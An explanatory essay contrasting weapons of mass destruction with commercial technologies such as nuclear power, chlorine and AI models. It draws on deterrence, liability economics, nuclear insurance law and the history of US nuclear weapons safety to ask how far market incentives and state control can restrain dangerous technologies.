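# Deterrence and state control of destructive technologies that are not sold commercially

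## What does it mean that a destructive technology is not sold commercially?

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons, along with any others of comparable destructive effect. Governments pay for them, own them and decide whether to use them. There is no lawful open market for them. A handful of states have nuclear weapons, and none sells them. Treaties of 1972 and 1993 ban their members from making or holding biological and chemical weapons. Makers of cars or medicines, by contrast, can lose customers or be sued, and those pressures do much to make ordinary products safer. For WMD, governments have relied mostly on threats of retaliation and control over who gets the technology. Some people now want to apply these tools to artificial intelligence, which companies develop and sell to the public, so it matters how far the tools depend on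 the absence of a market.

### How the United Nations defined the term

Diplomats arrived at the definition while deciding how to divide disarmament work between two UN commissions. The UN Security Council (1947) set up a Commission for Conventional Armaments to work on reducing ordinary arms, and kept atomic questions out of its remit because the UN Atomic Energy Commission already had them. American officials gave one reason for the split in the US Department of State's *General Disarmament Including Atomic Weapons*. They hoped to eliminate atomic weapons from national arsenals, but only to regulate and reduce conventional ones.

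The new commission therefore had to decide what it would not discuss. TIME reported that Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser, proposed counting anything that could destroy life and property on the scale of a plague, flood, famine or earthquake. The commission preferred a list, and its August 1948 resolution, quoted in *New Types and Systems of WMD* (Zaleski, 2011), covers "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons" and any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect" to these.

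Member states still cite that wording in the UN General Assembly's *Prohibition of the development and manufacture of new types of weapons* (2017), where they also ask negotiators to keep new types of weapon under review. They have done little beyond review. In 1975 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty to ban new kinds of WMD before anyone had built them, and later suggested infrasound and genetic weapons as candidates. Western governments objected to banning weapons that nobody could specify, and offered to negotiate over particular ones as they appeared. According to Zaleski, neither side changed its position much in the years that followed.

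Some scholars would rather drop the label "weapons of mass destruction". *Farewell to WMD* (Enemark, 2011) argues that it lumps together weapons with very different effects. One atomic bomb killed 68,000 people at Hiroshima. When members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, 13 people died, and in the First World War gas accounted for less than one per cent of battle deaths. The effects of biological weapons are harder to judge. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, yet a US government office estimated in 1993 that an anthrax attack on a large city could kill between 30,000 and three million, depending on conditions. Enemark gives that estimate little weight because the office itself called its assumptions somewhat arbitrary.

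Enemark worries that, in practice, grouping different weapons under the label "WMD" encourages governments to apply the same policy to all of them. Inspectors can track nuclear material, which is rare, but pathogens occur in nature and are kept in laboratories all over the world, so intercepting shipments does little to control them. The label can also mislead public debate. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials spoke of a "WMD" threat, which blurred the difference between the chemical weapons Iraq had used before and nuclear weapons, which it did not have.

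This is a strong objection when the question is how much damage a weapon does, and it is a good reason to judge each method of control weapon by weapon. But Enemark's figures don't change one thing the weapons have in common, which is that no company can lawfully sell any of them to the public.

### Three ways to restrain a dangerous technology

A maker has a market incentive for safety when reducing harm helps its sales or reputation, or lowers its liability or insurance costs. StarLink, a genetically engineered maize that American regulators had approved only for animal feed, turned up in human food in 2000, and a large grain merchant began rejecting carloads that might contain it. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) puts the developer's earnings from licensing StarLink at under $1 million and the cost of dealing with the contaminated crops at hundreds of millions. Other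 seed companies could see from these figures that contamination can cost far more than a product earns.

Deterrence aims to influence a different decision, whether to attack. A government can threaten harm that would outweigh the attacker's gain, or it can make the attack unlikely to succeed, for instance by issuing protective suits against gas. During the 1991 Gulf War, US Secretary of State James Baker threatened to use "all possible means" if Iraq turned to chemical or biological weapons, which Enemark reads as a hint at nuclear retaliation. Iraq had chemical weapons but did not fire them at the American-led forces, although nobody can be sure that Baker's threat was the reason.

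State control covers the ownership, licensing, secrecy, export restrictions and inspection by which governments limit who can have a technology. For example, the US government owned the work at the laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where physicists designed the first atomic bombs, and kept the results secret for as long as it could. In 1947 American officials proposed going much further, with an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with the raw material.

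Each of these approaches leaves gaps. Deterrence does little to prevent accidents, because nobody decides to have one. No threat of retaliation could have prevented the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military facility, which killed around 70 people. Market incentives depend on someone being able to refuse to buy or to sue, and the economics of liability explains why weapons don't meet this condition. State control depends on officials being able to find and count something, which a technology's commercial status can complicate.

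### Joy's contrast between weapons and products

In April 2000 *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a warning by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) contrasted two groups of technologies. The nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the 20th century were largely military and came out of government laboratories. Genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics, in which Joy included intelligent machines, had obvious commercial uses, and companies were doing nearly all of the development.

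Joy thought this changed who could do harm. A nuclear weapon required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical programmes tended to be large. The newer technologies would need neither big facilities nor rare materials, so individuals or small groups could misuse them with knowledge alone. Unlike a bomb, they might also copy themselves, as an engineered organism can.

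Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies. States and companies would only keep to such an agreement if they could check on one another, and Joy inferred that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. Joy argued that verification was fairly simple in 1945, because military and civilian nuclear work were reasonably separable and other countries could measure the radioactivity from atomic tests. The two kinds of work are harder to separate in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. These fields are dual use, meaning that they have both civilian and military applications, and the same laboratory and equipment could often serve either.

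Commerce makes verification harder in two ways. It blurs what is forbidden, and it multiplies the places where forbidden work could be going on. Even if inspectors knew exactly what to look for, they would have to search the buildings and computer networks of many private companies, which have trade secrets and would resist. Scholars of arms control now treat these two problems as separate variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

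Joy's forecast about who would build the technology was right, at least for AI. Companies build the leading models and sell access to them.

Joy's forecast about small groups has held up in part. Schneier (2026), in *Using AI for Weapons Development*, quotes a report by the AI company Anthropic about a group in northern Yemen that was developing missiles and used the company's Claude models in place of human software engineers. The group used a commercial product for skilled weapons work, although its maker never meant to serve them. This falls short of mass destruction by "knowledge alone", however, since a missile also needs an engine, fuel and an airframe. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that AI developers and government institutes now regard a major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI's help as a credible concern, and it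 treats the first such attack as still to come. Joy also overstated how new the danger was. Aum Shinrikyo had made and used a nerve agent without state support five years before his essay appeared.

Two of Joy's predictions about nanotechnology did not come true. He expected molecular electronics to become enormously lucrative within the decade, and he thought the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that would build objects molecule by molecule, was quite likely by about 2020.

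Brown and Duguid foresaw this kind of miss. In their reply to Joy, they argued that forecasters look at a technology in isolation and forget the courts, regulators, protesters and customers who restrain it. Experts in 1974 expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but only about 100 were operating by then. Genetically modified crops looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, until boycotts and regulation in several countries slowed them down. This is a fair point against Joy, who wrote that society had "no plan, no control, no brakes". But Brown and Duguid also made a bad forecast. They were reassured by the limits of machines, and wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the learning and language of a five-year-old. A model that can stand in for a team of software engineers is well past that, so this reason for reassurance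 no longer holds.

The evidence since 2000 mostly favours Joy's inference about verification, though the essay's own examples are weak. Joy cited the 1972 ban on biological weapons as a model of relinquishment, but the Soviet Union had joined that treaty, and anthrax escaped from one of its military sites in 1979. Nuclear technology was also never as separable from commerce as Joy supposed, as the trade in uranium shows.

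### Five things between a weapon and a product

"Not commercial" is a matter of degree. The table ranges from nuclear warheads, which have no market, to general AI models, which have a very large one. "Fails" here includes accident, theft and misuse.

| | Who may buy it | Who makes it | Who suffers if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warhead | Nobody on a market; a few governments commission their own | Government weapons complexes, often with hired contractors | People near an accident; whole cities in a war |
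| Enriched uranium | Licensed power companies and research centres, mainly for low-enriched fuel; governments for most of the rest | A small number of enrichment companies, many with state owners, and government plants | Workers and neighbours; anyone whom a diverted stock later threatens |
| Power reactor | Electricity companies and governments, with a regulator's licence | Companies in a few countries, several of them state-owned | The operator, its neighbours and people downwind, sometimes abroad |
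| Chlorine, an industrial chemical that armies have used as a weapon | Businesses and water utilities, under safety rules | Chemical companies | Workers, people near plants and railways, victims of a gas attack |
| General AI model | Almost anyone; some models are free to download | Mostly companies | Users, and people who have never used it |

The buyers in the table vary much more than the people harmed. In every row, some of the harm falls on people who neither made nor bought the technology, which economists call an externality. The rows differ in whether there is also a paying customer with a reason to demand safety. An electricity company has such a reason because it loses its reactor in a meltdown, but a family living downwind had no say in the purchase.

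Private firms earn money even from nuclear warheads, because the US government hires contractors to run Los Alamos and other weapons sites. But the government is their only customer for this work, and it also writes the rules and decides what the public may know.

Enriched uranium does not fit Joy's tidy picture of the nuclear age, because it is both sold commercially and controlled by states. Companies sell low-enriched uranium, the ordinary fuel of power reactors, under contract like other industrial goods. The enrichment plants that make it could also produce material for weapons, so governments license the trade. International inspectors also apply safeguards, which are accounting checks and inspections to detect whether anyone is diverting civilian material to weapons.

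A reactor is closer to the commercial end, but it can cause the kind of damage a weapon does without anyone diverting anything from it. In 1981 Sweden proposed that a treaty on radiological weapons should also prohibit attacks on civilian nuclear installations, because such an attack could spread radioactive material. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear site near Baghdad that year, and Zaleski notes that the attack made the proposal more urgent for some states. Others thought the proposal would only prolong the negotiations.

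Chlorine is used to disinfect drinking water and make plastics, but the German army also released it against Allied trenches in 1915. No government could ban chlorine without closing much of its own chemical industry, so the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the use of toxic chemicals as weapons and leaves peaceful trade lawful. Inspectors therefore have to judge what chemicals are for as well as measure how much there is, so the verification problem Joy describes also arises in this older industry.

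A general AI model is the furthest from the warhead, and in one respect it falls outside the scale because it is not a physical material. Chlorine has to be transported in tanks, and Joy noted that ideas, unlike uranium or plutonium, need no mining or refining and can be copied by anyone. The same is true of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and its developer cannot recall the copies. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and the difference between the first and last rows of the table is some reason to take the warning seriously. The middle rows may be better guides because they cover things that companies sell and governments already restrict.

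## Why do market incentives make products safer but not weapons of mass destruction?

Customers, courts, insurers and competitors can make a dangerous product costly for the company that sells it. These pressures depend on conditions that weapons of mass destruction mostly don't meet. Civil nuclear power meets some of them, so it is a rough test of how much a market can improve safety when the worst accident would be a catastrophe.

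### How a market rewards safety

If a company sells electric heaters that sometimes catch fire, the people most at risk are the ones who bought them. Once they hear about the fires, some will switch brands, and the company will lose sales before any court or regulator gets involved. This only works if buyers face the danger themselves, know about it and can buy from another company. A neighbour in the flat upstairs can't protect herself by switching brands, because she isn't the one buying the heater.

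Courts deal with part of that problem. If the fire spreads, the neighbour can sue and make the company pay for the harm, even though she was never its customer. To win compensation, she has to find the company and show that its product burned down her flat, and the company needs enough money to pay her. Economists had tended to treat injurers who can't pay and injurers who aren't caught as the same problem, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating them in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. The distinction matters for biological research because a laboratory that let a germ escape might have enough money to compensate every victim and still pay nothing, if nobody could trace the outbreak to it.

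Insurance lets companies pay a yearly premium instead of risking a rare but very large loss. Suppose a switch that cuts the power when a heater tips over would halve the number of fires. An insurer can offer a lower premium to companies that fit the switch, so they save money this year whether or not there would have been a fire. The insurer needs a record of past fires to set the premium, and a way to check that the switch is there.

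Engineers also learn what to fix from small accidents. After each fire, they can examine the burnt heater and correct the fault in next year's model. The first company to do this can advertise a safer heater and take customers from its competitors, provided the customers believe the advertisement.

Almost none of these market incentives apply to a nuclear warhead. The people in most danger live outside the country that owns it and have no realistic way to sue. An insurer would have almost no claims record, since the only nuclear attacks were the two in 1945. A government that wants a safer warhead has no rival supplier to switch to. Engineers can learn from accidents with individual weapons, but there has been no series of small nuclear wars from which people could learn to avoid a large one.

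A more basic difference is that warheads are designed to destroy cities. When a heater burns down a house, it has failed, so the company, its customers and its insurer all want fewer fires. But fixing every defect in every warhead would still leave the danger that someone uses one on purpose.

### When the maker cannot pay for the harm

Even where victims can sue, the threat of a lawsuit deters a maker less once the possible harm exceeds its wealth. Economists call such a maker judgment-proof because it can't pay in full for the harm it might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) provides the standard model. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings a $100,000 judgment the same as one that brings a $30,000 judgment, because either would take everything they have.

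In the model, a maker chooses how much to spend on care, x. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident does harm h, and the maker's wealth is w. Society as a whole does best when the maker keeps the cost of care plus the expected harm as low as possible:

x + p(x)·h

Under strict liability, a maker has to pay for any accident it causes, however careful it was. But it can't pay more than it has, so a maker that weighs only its own money will minimise

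x + p(x)·min(h, w)

where min(h, w) is whichever of the two is smaller. If the maker could pay for the whole harm, the two expressions are the same and self-interest leads it to take the right amount of care. If it couldn't, it stops too early. Society wants spending to continue until one more dollar of care prevents only one more dollar of expected harm, which is the point where −p′(x)·h = 1. The maker stops where −p′(x)·w = 1.

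Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm and the firm that might cause it is worth $10 billion. A precaution costing $50 million a year would cut the yearly risk of the accident from 0.2% to 0.1%. Society would save 0.1% of $100 billion, or $100 million a year, twice the cost of the precaution. The firm would save only 0.1% of the $10 billion it could lose, or $10 million a year, so it declines. The firm would have to be worth $50 billion to break even on the precaution.

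Shavell also considered other legal rules. Under a negligence rule, a maker pays only if it took less care than the law requires. This gives a stronger incentive, because taking the required precaution frees a firm from liability altogether rather than just making liability less likely. The law can also require the firm to insure itself for the full $100 billion. The table shows these cases with the same numbers, assuming that insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out.

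| | Expected yearly cost without the precaution | Expected yearly cost with it | Does the precaution pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $200 million | $150 million | Yes |
| $10 billion firm, strict liability | $20 million | $60 million | No |
| $10 billion firm, negligence rule | $20 million | $50 million | No |
| $30 billion firm, strict liability | $60 million | $80 million | No |
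| $30 billion firm, negligence rule | $60 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Fully insured firm, insurer can check the precaution | $200 million | $150 million | Yes |
| Fully insured firm, insurer cannot check it | $200 million | $250 million | No |

Of these arrangements, only compulsory insurance makes the $10 billion firm behave well, and only if the insurer can check what the firm does. Otherwise the premium stays at $200 million however the firm behaves, and the firm no longer has even its own $10 billion at risk. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company whose insurer can't tell how well it trains its nuclear plant operators. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, reached the same conclusion about checking, and added that such requirements can shut out firms with few assets whose business would have been worthwhile.

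Few firms in this position would buy full cover voluntarily. Nine-tenths of the $200 million premium would pay for losses the firm would never bear, since it would go bankrupt first.

Limited wealth also affects whether the firm enters the business. If the business earned $100 million a year before counting accidents, society would still be better off without it, because it costs society $150 million a year even with the precaution. The firm would go ahead anyway because it expects to lose only $20 million a year to accidents. Safety regulation doesn't fully solve this, because a firm that obeys an order to take the precaution still doesn't pay for the risk that remains. Shavell suggested criminal penalties as another remedy, since the fear of prison can influence people who have no more money to lose.

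### When people keep using an unsafe technology

In Shavell's model, the firm spends too little on safety, but Shavell assumes that somebody wants what it makes. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has asked how a technology could be unsafe enough to make the world much worse and still have users. He was discussing AI, but the question applies to technologies in general.

It starts with aeroplanes. If the risk of dying in a crash outweighs the value of a flight, people won't fly. If it doesn't, they will fly, and on average they will be better off even though some of them die. Either way, planes don't make the world worse. For an unsafe technology to do that, the danger has to fall mainly on people who don't use it, as it does with a virus that might escape from a laboratory. Even then, Garfinkel expects some correction over time. The more dangerous a technology is, the less reason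 anyone has to use it, and everyone has at least some reason to make it safer. A technology would stay badly unsafe only if four things were true at once:

- It benefits its users a great deal.
- The risk to the users themselves is small.
- The risk to other people is large.
- Its safety improves slowly.

Garfinkel thinks weapons of mass destruction fit unusually well the conditions under which a technology is adopted while still dangerous. Nuclear weapons may deter an invasion, and a government will accept a lot of risk for that. The danger to other people is large almost by definition, since the weapons are designed to kill them. Safety improves slowly because much of the danger comes from human decisions. A leader might misread an adversary's actions and launch an attack in response. Keeping a force ready to fire at short notice leaves less time to catch such a mistake, and better engineering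 can't remove that trade-off.

The condition about users' own risk is harder to meet. It holds fairly well in peacetime, when an accident with one warhead would be terrible for the people nearby but wouldn't threaten the survival of the government that owns it. It doesn't hold in a war between two nuclear powers, because each can expect the other to retaliate. Chemical and biological weapons fit even less well. A contagious disease can spread back to the attacker's own population, and by Enemark's figures, gas killed so few soldiers in the First World War that its military benefit looks modest. This may be partly why most governments were willing to ban both.

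A critic in the same exchange accepted the logic but found it too hopeful. People may avoid unsafe technology when all else is equal, but a country that wants to be stronger than its rival may accept a risk it would otherwise refuse. The critic gave the example of the United States, which kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air even though officials knew that some would crash.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose flying these patrols adds 10 to a country's score if its rival has none, falling behind subtracts 10, and the risk of accidents subtracts 3. If neither country flies them, both score 0. If only one does, it scores 7 and the other scores −10. If both do, the advantages cancel out and each scores −3. Each country scores higher by flying the patrols whatever its rival does, since 7 is more than 0 and −3 is more than −10. Both therefore fly them, and both face a greater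 risk of accidents without gaining an advantage.

Customers can reward a company that takes the time to make its product safe, even when it is racing other companies. Hostile states also race one another, but they have no customers to reward them for taking that time.

Garfinkel largely agreed that competition could have this effect, given the right conditions. The critic granted that the United States had a reason to reduce the danger and eventually came to rely on missiles and submarines instead. But it had time to change because none of its accidents was catastrophic for the country. Garfinkel also suggested that nuclear weapons might do more good than harm if they make war between great powers much less likely. Whether they do depends on how well deterrence works, which the argument about users and bystanders can't settle.

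Garfinkel and the critic disagreed more about how to prevent accidents. Garfinkel described this as largely an engineering problem. The critic thought that checklists, maintenance and an organisation's culture mattered as much, and gave the Chernobyl reactor disaster as an example. If the critic is right, an insurer will have trouble observing much of what keeps a dangerous plant safe, and Shavell found that insurance can make things worse in that situation.

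### Nuclear power as a test

Civil nuclear power is a commercial industry whose worst accidents can harm people many miles away. The United States has 94 licensed reactors at 54 sites, which supply about 20% of its electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). The reactors' owners can be sued or go bankrupt, and they would lose the plant in a meltdown.

Customers add little to nuclear plant owners' incentive to operate safely. Electricity from a badly run plant is the same as electricity from a well-run one, and most of the people who use it live far from the plant. Thirteen American reactors closed permanently between 2013 and 2022, seven of them because they could not compete in their regional electricity markets. This competition pushes owners to cut costs, which may include spending on safety.

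Insurers will cover only a small part of the worst case. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits how much the nuclear industry has to pay after an accident and ensures that the money is available up to that limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover. The owner of each site must buy as much liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million. If damages exceed that, the owners of all large reactors share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. This pool includes 95 reactors (the 94 licensed ones and a retired one in California), so it adds up to about $15 billion. A 5% surcharge can bring the total to about $16.3 billion for each accident. Above that, the industry owes nothing, and Congress decides whether to find other money for the victims.

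The Act also helps victims by requiring owners to accept all liability for damage to the public and, after a severe release of radiation, to give up most of their legal defences.

In Shavell's model, the Act is a legal cap on the industry's liability. But the owner of the damaged reactor would owe far less than $16.3 billion. Its insurance pays the first $500 million, and it then owes the same share as every other owner, which for a company with a single reactor is at most about $166 million, payable at no more than $24.7 million a year. Under the pool, carelessness at one plant therefore costs its owner no more than it costs an equally large owner elsewhere in the country. The pool does give each owner a financial reason to care how the others run their plants.

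Insurance premiums are too small to change much either. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million in 2025. No owner would make a $50 million improvement to save part of that. Most of the pressure on owners must come from the fear of losing the plant and from the Commission, which licenses them.

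Critics call the liability cap a subsidy because it spares the nuclear industry the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. They point to Fukushima, where three Japanese reactors released radiation in 2011. The damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports, while the American limit for a similar accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims get a secure source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers. No American accident has cost more than private insurance could cover. The most expensive was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

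The critics are right that this is a subsidy, at least for the part of the risk above the cap. A good safety record doesn't prove that the subsidy costs nothing, because the public would pay only after an accident much worse than any the country has had. It is less clear how much the cap weakens the incentive to be careful. An electricity company worth $10 billion couldn't pay for a Fukushima with or without the Act, and victims are probably better off with a claim on the pool than on a bankrupt company. The cap matters more to companies and investors rich enough to pay for damage above it. The industry still considers the cap a precondition for building any new reactor in the United States, which suggests that the protection is valuable.

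Fear of liability can make wealthy backers cautious. Japan agreed in March 2026 to help fund a $40 billion project to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. Nuclear-news reported in *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026) that the deal had stalled by July because Japanese lenders feared they might be liable for a meltdown. American officials had given them only verbal assurances that they would not be.

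The subsidy is easier to see for the smallest reactors. The owner of a plant whose reactors each produce less than 100 megawatts has to buy at most $74 million of insurance, and the federal government pays for any further damage up to $560 million. Some other countries also leave most of the risk with the state. In Argentina the operator is liable for $80 million, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2026), and public funds cover any further damage without limit.

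The market gives reactor owners some reason to be careful, but mainly to protect their own property. It also gives them reason to prevent harm to others, but only up to a point well short of the worst case. Beyond that point, governments have to supply both the safety rules and the money.

### Why it is hard to sue a weapons maker

Governments are not judgment-proof in Shavell's sense. The United States could pay $100 billion in damages. But it decides when people may sue it, and the law that allows claims for federal employees' negligence makes exceptions for policy judgments and wartime combat. Someone harmed by a weapon might try suing the manufacturer instead, but American law restricts those suits too.

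In 1983 David Boyle, a US Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the coast of Virginia but drowned because he could not get out of the sinking aircraft. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded $725,000. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the US Supreme Court set out the government contractor defence and sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the company qualified for it.

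A company can use the government contractor defence against a claim about the design of military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the company warned the government of any dangers it knew about that the government didn't. Without the duty to warn, a company would have a reason to keep quiet about a risk, since it might lose the contract if it spoke up.

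The majority reasoned that choosing a military design means trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that juries should not second-guess officials who have made that choice. It also expected contractors to pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government through higher prices. In an ordinary market, such price increases are part of how liability works, because when lawsuits make a dangerous heater more expensive, some customers buy a safer one. A government could likewise order a better hatch, but the majority thought officials, not courts, should make that decision.

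Justice William Brennan objected that Boyle's family could have won compensation if the company had designed "such a death trap for a commercial firm". He also pointed out that the defence could protect the maker even when an official had approved the plans without noticing the defect, so that nobody had weighed safety against anything else. This is a serious weakness in the majority's argument, although the duty to warn limits it where the maker knew of the danger.

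The defence may shield contractors from paying for a dangerous design that the government approved, but careless work can still cost them money. In 2016 a suicide bomber employed by a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, killed five people at an American base in Afghanistan. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him properly. Winston Hencely, a soldier permanently disabled by the blast, sued the company. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that federal law did not block the suit, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct at issue. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that contractors will reconsider their risks and prices as a result.

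The Price-Anderson Act also protects contractors that run nuclear facilities, including weapons sites, for the US Department of Energy. Their liability for an accident in the United States can reach $16.6 billion, but the department pays all of it. Even a rich contractor therefore risks little of its own money in a lawsuit over a nuclear accident. The department's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) recommended keeping this protection in full for work inside the country. The department can fine contractors for breaking safety rules, though it is also their customer and wants the weapons. For non-profit contractors, the fines can't exceed the management fee for the contract. Contractors' employees and directors can face criminal penalties if they break the rules knowingly and wilfully.

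## What keeps a state weapons programme safe when it has no customers?

Mostly, the people who work in a state weapons programme keep it safe. In the United States, whose records are unusually open, laboratory engineers found many of the dangers in nuclear weapons and spent years persuading officials to fix them. They tended to succeed after an accident, when the armed forces no longer needed a risky practice, or when Congress and the newspapers took an interest. In the meantime, governments tolerated the danger because they badly wanted the weapons, though not always for military reasons.

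### Why governments pay for these weapons

The usual explanation is that a state builds nuclear weapons when it faces a military threat it can't otherwise meet. The political scientist Scott Sagan called this the security model in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), and argued that it explains some cases well and others badly. It fits the Soviet Union, where Stalin reportedly told the programme's leaders after the attack on Hiroshima in August 1945 that a bomb would "remove a great danger from us".

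India's bomb is harder to explain as a response to a foreign threat. China, which had beaten India in a war in 1962, tested a bomb in 1964, and American intelligence thought India could follow within about four years, but India took ten. Sagan's domestic politics model explains the delay by who inside a country gains from a bomb. Indian nuclear scientists lobbied for one while several leaders resisted, until Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a test in 1974. The armed services had no say in how the device might fit their plans, and the defence minister heard about the final decision ten days before the test. Gandhi's popularity, which had been at a record low, rose by a third in the month after the test. Sagan admits that nobody has firm evidence of her motives.

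For France, Sagan prefers a norms model, in which weapons are symbols of what a modern or powerful state ought to have. When a strategist sent President Charles de Gaulle a book on nuclear doctrine, de Gaulle replied that the only important question was "Will France remain France?" The French government began secret weapons research in 1954, two years before the Suez crisis that supposedly persuaded it not to rely on the United States. West Germany, Italy and other neighbours faced much the same Soviet threat but didn't build a bomb.

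*Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* defends the security model against Sagan, arguing that security concerns shape domestic politics and norms. That is plausible for France, which faced a Soviet threat, but it doesn't explain why Indian leaders left their generals out.

A state's motive for building a weapon can affect how safe the weapon is, because a user who expects to handle it has more reason to care about its safety than a politician who wants a successful test. South African scientists first developed a nuclear device without consulting the military, and by Sagan's account it was too large for an aircraft to carry. The military's engineering organisation took over in 1978 and had the device redesigned because it did not meet the organisation's standards for safety and reliability.

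### One buyer with several jobs

The only buyer in a market, which economists call a monopsony, could insist on safety because its suppliers have nobody else to sell to. But the US government also regulated its own weapons, so officials who admitted a fault would have to pay for the repair, do without the weapon in the meantime and explain why they had approved it. Outsiders could rarely force them to admit a fault, because the faults were usually secret.

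The state also depends on experts who may want the programme to go ahead. When Indian officials were debating a bomb in the 1960s, the prime minister had estimates ranging from $42 million to $84 million. Homi Bhabha, who headed the country's Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that 50 bombs would cost less than $21 million, but he had left out the reactors and the plants needed to make the material.

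American engineers had the opposite problem, which was getting officials to listen to bad news. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, the laboratory that does much of the engineering on American nuclear weapons, warned that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be retired or refitted. The response was "mostly delaying actions", according to a history by William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official, which the National Security Archive (2022) obtained and published. Sandia staff made their case with a board of weapon parts damaged by fire and crushing. Some defence officials were furious because they took the display as an attack on how they managed the stockpile.

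Stevens wanted as many government weapons specialists as possible to read this history. Sandia restricted it because it was so detailed. He then wrote a shorter version, which the Department of Energy also restricted. Some details of weapon design have to stay secret, but the department responsible for the weapons was also deciding who could read about their faults, and it had a stake in that decision.

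Rivalry between agencies provided some of the pressure that competition provides in a market. Sandia worked for the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and later for the Department of Energy, so its engineers could criticise bombs that the Air Force was happy with, but they couldn't take their complaint to another buyer.

### Always and never

Sandia National Laboratories, in a release about a documentary film, says that nuclear weapons must always work if called upon and never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malice. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the "always/never dilemma". In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan argues that political leaders had asked the military to do the impossible.

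A made-up example shows why the two goals conflict. Suppose a switch fails to close 1 time in 100 when ordered to, and closes by itself in 1 crash out of 1,000. With two switches, a designer can require both to close or only one.

| Arrangement | Works when ordered | Closes the circuit in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 99% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two switches, both needed | 98% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
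| Two switches, either is enough | 99.99% | About 1 in 500 |

Requiring both switches seems worthwhile because it greatly improves safety and only slightly reduces reliability. But the one-in-a-million figure depends on the switches failing independently, and in a real crash the same fire or impact can damage both.

Procedures involve the same trade-off as switches. For some ships' weapons, the US Navy used to have a local commander keep a removable part until the decision to fire. Stevens wrote that the Navy would not accept this procedure for submarine missiles because it would have made them slower to launch.

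### Bombers in the air

In 1958 General Thomas Power, who led the US Air Force's nuclear bomber force, Strategic Air Command, began keeping armed bombers in the air. These aircraft would survive a surprise attack that destroyed the airfields, so they helped give the United States a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011) reports that as many as 12 B-52s were in the air at any moment, on 24-hour flights, and that the command flew up to 75 such missions a day during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later wrote of them with respect.

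Crews had often carried a bomb's nuclear core separately, which ruled out a nuclear explosion in a crash, but newer bombs had the core sealed inside. The military's Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor" in 1958, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that a crash could still scatter plutonium.

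Sandia's engineers were less confident than the Joint Chiefs. In a 1959 study they wrote that keeping weapons ready made safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". They also worried that an accidental explosion might turn the public and allies against the weapons and lead to cuts in the nuclear force, a worry that is about as close as the programme came to a company's fear for its reputation.

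On 24 January 1961, within a week of Power's public announcement of the flights, the right wing of a B-52 failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight crew died, and two four-megaton bombs fell as the aircraft broke up. One came down by parachute and went through most of the steps that normally lead to a detonation, but a switch still set to "safe" kept it from detonating. The other fell without a parachute, and the impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's contacts.

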